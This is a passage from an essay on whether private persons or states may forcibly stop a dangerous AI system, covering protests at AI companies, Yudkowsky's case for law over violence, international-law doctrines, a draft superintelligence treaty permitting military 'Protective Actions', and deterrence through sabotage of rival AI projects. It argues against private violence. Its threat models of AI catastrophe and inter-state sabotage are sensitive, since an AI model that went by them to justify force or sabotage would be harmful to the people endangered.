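One can also defend Kaufmyn without claiming that she had a right to stop OpenAI. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. People who do this accept their punishment, which shows that they are sincere and still respect the legal system as a whole. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences" and wanted to get her message out.

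A private person needs no authorisation to try to persuade the public, because she leaves the decision to others. If she tries to make it impossible for a company to continue, she has taken the decision herself. Kaufmyn's chain did a little of both. It stopped employees from using the door, but nobody could have expected it to hold for long. In August 2026, students occupied OpenAI's Washington office, and police removed 13 of them after two hours (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). A nonviolent blockade that kept every engineer out for six months would still be an attempt to stop the company.

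Whether an act coerces or persuades does not depend on whether the person faces or accepts punishment for it. A man who burns down a data centre and waits for the police may be sincere, but serving ten years in prison would not give him the right to endanger the guards. In a 2006 case about people who broke into an air base to hinder the Iraq war, the British judge Lord Hoffmann described a kind of bargain in which protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, and in return the authorities show restraint and judges take the protesters' motives into account. Kaufmyn's sentence roughly fits this description, since she could have gone to jail for a year.

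Hunger strikes are harder to classify. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI refused food for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices, demanding that Dario Amodei meet him and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* asks whether this is "borderline violent", because a death would burden the company's leaders with guilt. The strike did put pressure on them, but it is closer to a plea than to a blockade, because Reichstadter endangered only himself, took nothing that belonged to Amodei, and left him free to refuse.

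### Yudkowsky's argument that only law can stop AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects private force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), even though he has warned for decades that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He wrote the essay in April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house.

Yudkowsky first distinguishes lawful from unlawful force. In a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so anyone who wants to avoid it can. A person who refuses to pay taxes, for example, knows what will happen. Private attackers give their victims no such chance, and there is no limit to who might attack. He accepts that laws can be very unjust, but thinks people living under even a bad law are better off if they can predict it.

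Second, he argues that private violence would not work. If one company closed, its researchers would join others and its competitors would buy the chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the victims, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He would leave a product that endangers only informed customers to them and the company, and let cities or countries make their own rules about one that endangers people nearby. But superintelligence would endanger people on the other side of the world, so he thinks a ban has to apply everywhere. He therefore wants a treaty under which the specialised chips go to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres.

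This second argument fits the invented case less well, because there the danger comes from one system and stopping it would remove the danger. The argument is also incomplete, because if violence were wrong only when it fails, it would be right when it works. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that people should distrust themselves when they conclude that a good end justifies terrible means, since human minds are prone to that mistake. This is close to Locke's worry about self-love, and it applies even to someone whose plan seems certain to succeed. The people an attacker might kill also have claims of their own, and most of them, like the night guard, have done nothing to forfeit them.

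Some commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reply that states do not always provide lawful force. One points to the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I because he was violating established rules. On this view, force was legitimate because it was faithful to those rules, regardless of which side was the state. Governments can also use force arbitrarily, for instance by choosing whom to prosecute, or suppress the groups that people would need to resist peacefully.

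The example shows that state force can be illegitimate, but it gives little support to private individuals. Parliament and the Continental Congress, which other commenters mention, were public bodies that claimed to represent their countries. Locke defended resistance to tyrants, but he expected it only when most of the people felt the abuse. A government that declines to ban AI has not become a tyranny. If a government jailed people for publishing evidence that a system was dangerous, the case for breaking that law would be very strong. Rawls would expect an engineer who broke it to accept arrest, but the engineer could leak the evidence in secret and still not hurt anybody.

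Commenters also dispute whether violence fails. One notes that several former members of the Weather Underground, an American group that bombed buildings in the 1970s, now have good university posts. Another replies that their careers are irrelevant because the group did not achieve its aims. In a meta-analysis of experiments by Orazani and colleagues (2021), news articles about non-violent protests made readers somewhat more favourable to the cause (by 0.25 standard deviations), while articles about violent protests had no clear effect (−0.04, with a margin that included zero). This is decent evidence about sympathy, but it doesn't show how governments respond. One critic adds that groups which succeed by violence often escape the label.

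*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that after a violent attack, governments would treat AI safety as a security threat, and companies would classify their research and cancel outside audits. Bystanders would then lose the evidence they need to ask a court or regulator to stop a dangerous system.

### Whether a rival may object

Someone who objects to a dangerous AI system may be running one himself. In April 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its conversion from a charity into a business went to trial. His lawyer wanted Russell to tell the jury about the risk of human extinction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, and TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* quotes her remark that it was ironic that Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact space". But the reason she gave for refusing, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony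 on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), was that the case concerned a charitable trust, not the safety of AI.

OpenAI could be accused of something similar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the company called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" when it tried to exclude him, although Altman had signed the same warning about extinction as he had.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can lose the standing to condemn a wrong if they do it themselves, even when the condemnation is accurate. A heavy smoker, for example, is poorly placed to criticize others for smoking, but his warning that cigarettes cause cancer is still true. Similarly, an AI company that does what it condemns can lose its standing to blame a rival and still provide evidence that a regulator should examine. The regulator should check that evidence carefully, because the company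 may be hoping to gain customers.

The rival also has a weaker complaint on its own behalf. Two drivers racing through a town can hardly object to the danger they pose to each other, but a pedestrian can object to both. Under the related doctrine of unclean hands, a judge may refuse an injunction to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. That is fair if only the plaintiff would suffer. But if nobody else could sue, turning the rival away would also leave the farmer, who did nothing wrong, in danger.

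A company can sincerely ask for a law to stop everyone while continuing its own work, just as a factory owner can burn coal because his competitors do and still support a ban that would also bind him. He would be a hypocrite if he wanted his own factory exempted. A rival that objects to a dangerous AI system can show that it isn't seeking such an exemption by offering to accept the same tests and suspension for its own system.

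## When other states may act

Sometimes the rival is another country. Suppose the company's home regulator has read the estimate of 1 in 10,000 and decided to let the system run. The government of the farmer's country reads the same estimate and wants the system turned off. It is responsible for 80 million people, 1 per cent of those at risk, so it expects the system to kill one of them this year. But it has no authority over the company, and the servers are in another country.

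### The rule against force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against one another. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to keep the peace, though any of its five permanent members can veto this, including the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. Customary law, which binds states through their general practice, also forbids them to coerce one another without force in matters that each may decide for itself.

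The farmer's government may still take unfriendly steps, such as ending chip sales to the company's country, cutting off aid or closing its own market to the system, unless it has promised not to. International lawyers call such steps retorsion. The government's freedom to take them resembles a chipmaker's privilege to refuse to sell.

Self-defence does not fit the invented case, because neither running a dangerous system nor having an accident is an armed attack. Many lawyers think that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, and they usually take the standard from the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837, British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship that was carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving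 no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that learned that its neighbour was about to use an AI system to shut down its power grid might meet that standard. A small chance of an accident some time this year would not meet it, because the government would have months to deliberate.

### Consent and necessity

Other doctrines can excuse an act that would normally wrong another state. The main guide to them is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

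Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot complain about it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. If the home government invites foreign engineers to disconnect one data centre, they may not disconnect a second one or copy the company's files. The consent must also come from someone entitled to give it. A provincial governor probably cannot admit foreign troops, and the company cannot consent on its country's behalf.

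A state must actually express its consent. Outsiders may not act on the assumption that it would have agreed if asked. This is stricter than the rule for rescuing a sleeping man, which makes sense because a government can normally answer. Article 20 also concerns only the state whose rights the act would violate, so it leaves open whether the people a rescue protects can refuse it.

Under Article 25, necessity can excuse a breach that prevents something worse, as it can in domestic law. In March 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no state protested.

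The farmer's government would find it much harder to rely on necessity. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A state cannot plead necessity if it had a lawful alternative, even a slower or more expensive one. It also cannot do so if it contributed substantially to the danger, which might rule out a government that had sold the company its chips.

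The imminence requirement is less strict than it sounds. In 1997, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered Hungary's decision to abandon a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The judges said even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. They still ruled against Hungary, partly because it had other ways to deal with the problem and had helped to cause it.

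The AI accident is far from certain, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year. The farmer's government could answer that the risk itself is the peril, and that good evidence establishes it. The International Law Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future where the evidence clearly establishes a peril. But if a 1 in 10,000 chance were enough, states could also plead necessity to justify acting against one another's dams and reactors. A well-supported estimate of 1 in 10 would be much harder to dismiss.

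Even then, necessity would not excuse an attack on the data centre. Under Article 26, nothing excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no state can release another from it, and the ban on aggression is such a norm. Bombing the *Torrey Canyon* was different because the ship was a wreck at sea, so no state's territory was attacked. Necessity could at most excuse something milder, such as freezing the company's assets in breach of an investment treaty. The state might still have to pay for the loss, as the shipowner did after the storm in Duluth, and it would have to comply with the treaty again once the danger ended.

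### How a state can lose its complaint

After the event, a state can also lose its right to complain under Article 45, either by waiver or by acquiescence, which means behaving as though it had dropped the matter. Suppose an earlier accident blacked out hospitals in the farmer's country, in breach of a treaty. If his government accepts a payment and signs a release, it has waived its complaint. If it knows all the facts and does nothing for decades, it may have acquiesced.

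Courts do not readily infer that a state has given up a claim by waiting to raise it. Nauru waited until 1983 to write to Australia about land that phosphate mining had ruined before the island became independent in 1968. The ICJ still agreed to hear the case, partly because Nauru's president had twice raised the matter with Australian officials.

A government can settle only its own complaint. The International Law Commission gives cases involving people's lives or liberty as examples of when a state may not "pocket compensation and walk away". So if the home country paid the farmer's government to keep quiet while the system went on endangering him, the payment would not settle other states' complaints.

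Article 45 does not cover forfeiture. Unlike Brad, who loses his protection against force when he threatens Olivia, a state keeps its protection even if it behaves badly. The nearest equivalent to forfeiture is a countermeasure, in which an injured state suspends one of its own duties to a wrongdoer to make it comply. For example, if the home country broke an AI safety treaty, the injured state might suspend an aviation agreement. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it must not involve force.

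### Which states may complain

Other states may take countermeasures or sue only if the home state has broken a duty to someone. Articles 42 and 48 set out which states may then hold it responsible.

| Who may complain | Article | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A state to which the other owed the duty individually | 42 | Two states promise each other not to run a certain kind of system, and one does |
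| A state that the breach affects more than others | 42 | A system that a treaty forbids causes an accident that cuts off one neighbour's power |
| Every party to a treaty under which each party's restraint depends on the others' | 42 | Ten states agree to pause, and one secretly continues |
| Every party to a treaty that protects a common interest | 48 | A state skips a safety test that the treaty requires, and a distant party objects |
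| Every state, if the duty is to the international community as a whole | 48 | A government uses an AI system to commit genocide |

Injured states, as defined in Article 42, may seek every remedy and take countermeasures. Under Article 48, other states may demand that the breach stop and not recur, and may claim reparation for its victims. The law is unsettled on whether they may also take countermeasures.

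In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice had a chance to decide whether states may object to a danger they share with everyone. On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its plans for atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Australia complained of fallout on its own territory and interference with ships and aircraft, but also claimed that all states had a right to be free of such tests. France refused to take part in the case. According to the court's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, the judges ordered France on 22 June to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while the case continued, but France went on testing.

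France then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice ruled by 9 votes to 6 that Australia's claim "no longer had any object", so it never decided whether Australia could sue on everyone's behalf. The court also held that France's public statements bound it, even though it had made no agreement with anyone. A government that publicly undertook to keep a dangerous AI system switched off might bind itself in the same way. One judge in the majority, André Gros, thought that Australia had disqualified itself by supporting British and American tests.

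The court answered the standing question much more clearly in a later case, at least for treaties. In November 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia is thousands of miles from Myanmar, and the victims were not its citizens. Myanmar argued that only an injured state could sue. In July 2022, the judges rejected this argument by 15 votes to 1. As the law firm Fietta explains, they held that any party to the Genocide Convention may hold another responsible, even if it has no special interest of its own. The parties have a common interest in preventing genocide, so each owes its duties under the convention to all the others.

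Myanmar also argued that there was no dispute for the court to settle, partly because it had never rejected The Gambia's specific claims. It had left a formal letter from The Gambia unanswered for a month. The International Court of Justice (2022) inferred from this silence, and from Myanmar's earlier denials, that Myanmar rejected the accusation. If silence could not count as rejection, a government could avoid being sued by not replying.

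The judges gave their final ruling on 19 November 2026, after eleven other states had intervened. They found that Myanmar had violated the convention, the first time the court had condemned a state for genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The case had taken seven years. In the invented case, the system would be expected to kill 700 people in that time. A temporary order can come sooner, but even in the 44 days that Australia waited for one, the system would be expected to kill about 12 people.

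### Whether a danger to everyone creates a duty to everyone

The Gambia could sue Myanmar because Myanmar had joined a treaty against genocide. No treaty forbids running an AI system with a known fault, and a rule about who may complain when a state breaches a duty does not create that duty.

A duty might come from customary law, which requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing such harm cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. That description fits a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ added that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

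Courts could reasonably extend this duty to an AI accident that could strike anywhere, though none has done so. Even then, a risky system would not always be unlawful, because the duty is to take care, not to guarantee safety. A home government might have done enough if it had made the company test its system and had no reason to expect an accident. It would have a much weaker defence if it knew of the fault and let the system run until the repair.

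If the duty exists, the farmer's government may demand that the home state fulfil it. This gives the farmer a spokesman, which matters because he has no vote in the home state. The duty does not give his government a right to stop the system by force, just as The Gambia's standing to sue Myanmar did not give it a right to invade.

### Consent by treaty

States can avoid some of these difficulties by agreeing in advance to let others act. After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, governments adopted a convention on when a coastal state may intervene on the high seas to prevent oil pollution. African states went further in 2000, when they gave the African Union a right to intervene in member states in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent would still justify force if the state's government objected at the time.

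In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that relies on advance consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban new training runs that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They would monitor smaller runs and put large groups of AI chips under inspection.

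Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions", including military force, to stop someone from building or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The member needs credible evidence that a violation is happening or about to happen, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. It may use force only as a last resort and, except in an emergency, must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

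The draft also bars members from using a protective action to change a government or annex territory. As soon as security permits, they must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. An Executive Council reviews each action and can call for sanctions against a member that abused the power. In return, members promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the requirements.

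Unlike the June order against Anthropic, these terms require the intervener to say publicly what would make it stop, which is an important improvement. Their weakest point is that each member judges the evidence and decides for itself whether to act, and the review comes afterwards. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, the two members best able to attack others and the hardest to punish. The duty to minimise harm to civilians is also "subject to mission requirements", which gives commanders a lot of discretion.

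Article XII would not cover the hypothetical case. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence while letting people keep using current AI. Stopping a system that might cause an ordinary accident, even one that killed a million people, would require a different treaty.

### States that never signed

Article XII also applies to non-members, which ordinary treaty law does not allow because a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them. The members, like the users of an AI system, can waive only their own complaints, so their promise not to retaliate would not bind a non-member they had bombed.

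A state that joins and later leaves remains subject to protective actions under Article XV of the draft, which also requires it to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The state agreed to these terms when it joined, so the coalition can at least argue that the state's consent outlasts its membership.

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent because it faced UN sanctions for a 2006 nuclear test after withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which gives the Council authority over all UN members, and not under the treaty North Korea had left.

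To justify action against states that never joined, the draft treaty appeals to self-defence, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. If superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, as the draft claims, it would be hard to tell people in other countries to wait for an armed attack. A state might then have a moral right to act even if the law forbade it. An independent commission similarly called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia illegal but legitimate. The moral argument would depend on how large and certain the danger was, and the treaty would add little except a procedure for checking both.

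### Deterrence by sabotage

States might sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not anyone permits it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait to see how it turned out. Knowing this, each state would hold back from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading powers' situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would respond to provocations, build data centres away from cities and let one another inspect them.

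Researchers disagree about whether the prediction is right. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and others who think preventive attacks are unlikely at the other. They add that a rival might attack because it believed AI would give the United States overwhelming power, even if this was technically impossible. It might also mistake a private company's project for a government one. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

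Even if the prediction is right, it does not show that the sabotage would be permissible. If a jealous man smashes every car in his street that is faster than his own, his neighbours have a good reason to buy slow cars, but he has no right to smash the fast ones. Similarly, the precedents that Scher and colleagues give for protective actions, such as the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, show that states take such actions but not that the actions are permissible.

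These doctrines provide little legal basis for sabotage. No state has expressly agreed to let its rivals wreck its data centres, and repeatedly tolerating sabotage is not the express consent that Article 20 requires. Building a powerful AI system is not an armed attack, and it can justify countermeasures only if it breaches a duty. A state that is racing to build the same thing has also contributed to any necessity it might plead. Threatening sabotage can also be unlawful, because Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as its use. In 1996, the ICJ advised that if a particular use of force would be unlawful, so is a stated readiness to use it. Sabotage too mild to count as force would not violate Article 2(4), but it might still violate the ban on coercive interference.

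The aim of the threat also matters morally. It is meant to stop one state from dominating another, so it protects bystanders only by luck. If both powers ran equally dangerous systems, neither would gain an advantage, and this kind of deterrence would give them no reason to stop, even though the farmer would be in twice as much danger.

Another way to prevent such attacks is to remove the motive for them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Public promises would help, but a rival might expect a much stronger America to break them, or a later president to want something different. More binding measures would make it difficult or impossible for America to threaten a rival's survival, though some depend on technology that nobody has invented. If the rival is unsure whether AI could make America dominant,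 weaker reassurance may be enough. None of this would make an accident less likely, so it does not address the farmer's complaint.

### Escalation, error and pretext

An attack on a data centre could start a war. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000 and the war would kill 10 million people, that risk adds 100 expected deaths, which cancels everything the stop would achieve in the invented case.

The figures are very different for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see about a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which means 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. If an attack would remove that danger completely but might start a war that killed a billion people, it would on average save more lives than it took as long as the chance of war was below 80 per cent. Someone who thinks that a stop must prevent 20 deaths for each one it causes would accept at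 most a 4 per cent chance of war. An attack on one country's project would probably not remove the danger, however. If it only reduced the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9, the same person would accept at most a 0.4 per cent chance of war.

These results depend on knowing which projects are dangerous, and governments are often wrong about what their rivals are building. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. Even good intelligence can mislead if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose agencies watch 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous. They identify 9 of the 10, but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the safe ones, which is about 50. Only 9 of the 59 suspected projects, or about 15 per cent, are dangerous, so a state that attacked all of them would mostly hit safe ones.

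Inspections are the obvious way to avoid attacking a state by mistake. Under the 2025 draft, a member must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Executive Council calls for it, up to 20 times a year. But the council has to agree unanimously, so either the United States or China could block an inspection. Non-members have not agreed to admit inspectors, so an attack on them is more likely to be a mistake.

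A government can also cite a danger that it doesn't believe in. In August 1914, Germany justified its invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg as necessary, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. Treaties can provide a pretext too. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Turkish troops have remained in the north.

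The draft bans permanent occupation, which addresses the Cypriot problem, but an intervener could still gain a lead in AI instead of land. It might destroy a competitor's data centre, say this made the world safer, and continue its own project. Like a rival company, it would be more credible if it had already accepted the same limits and inspections.
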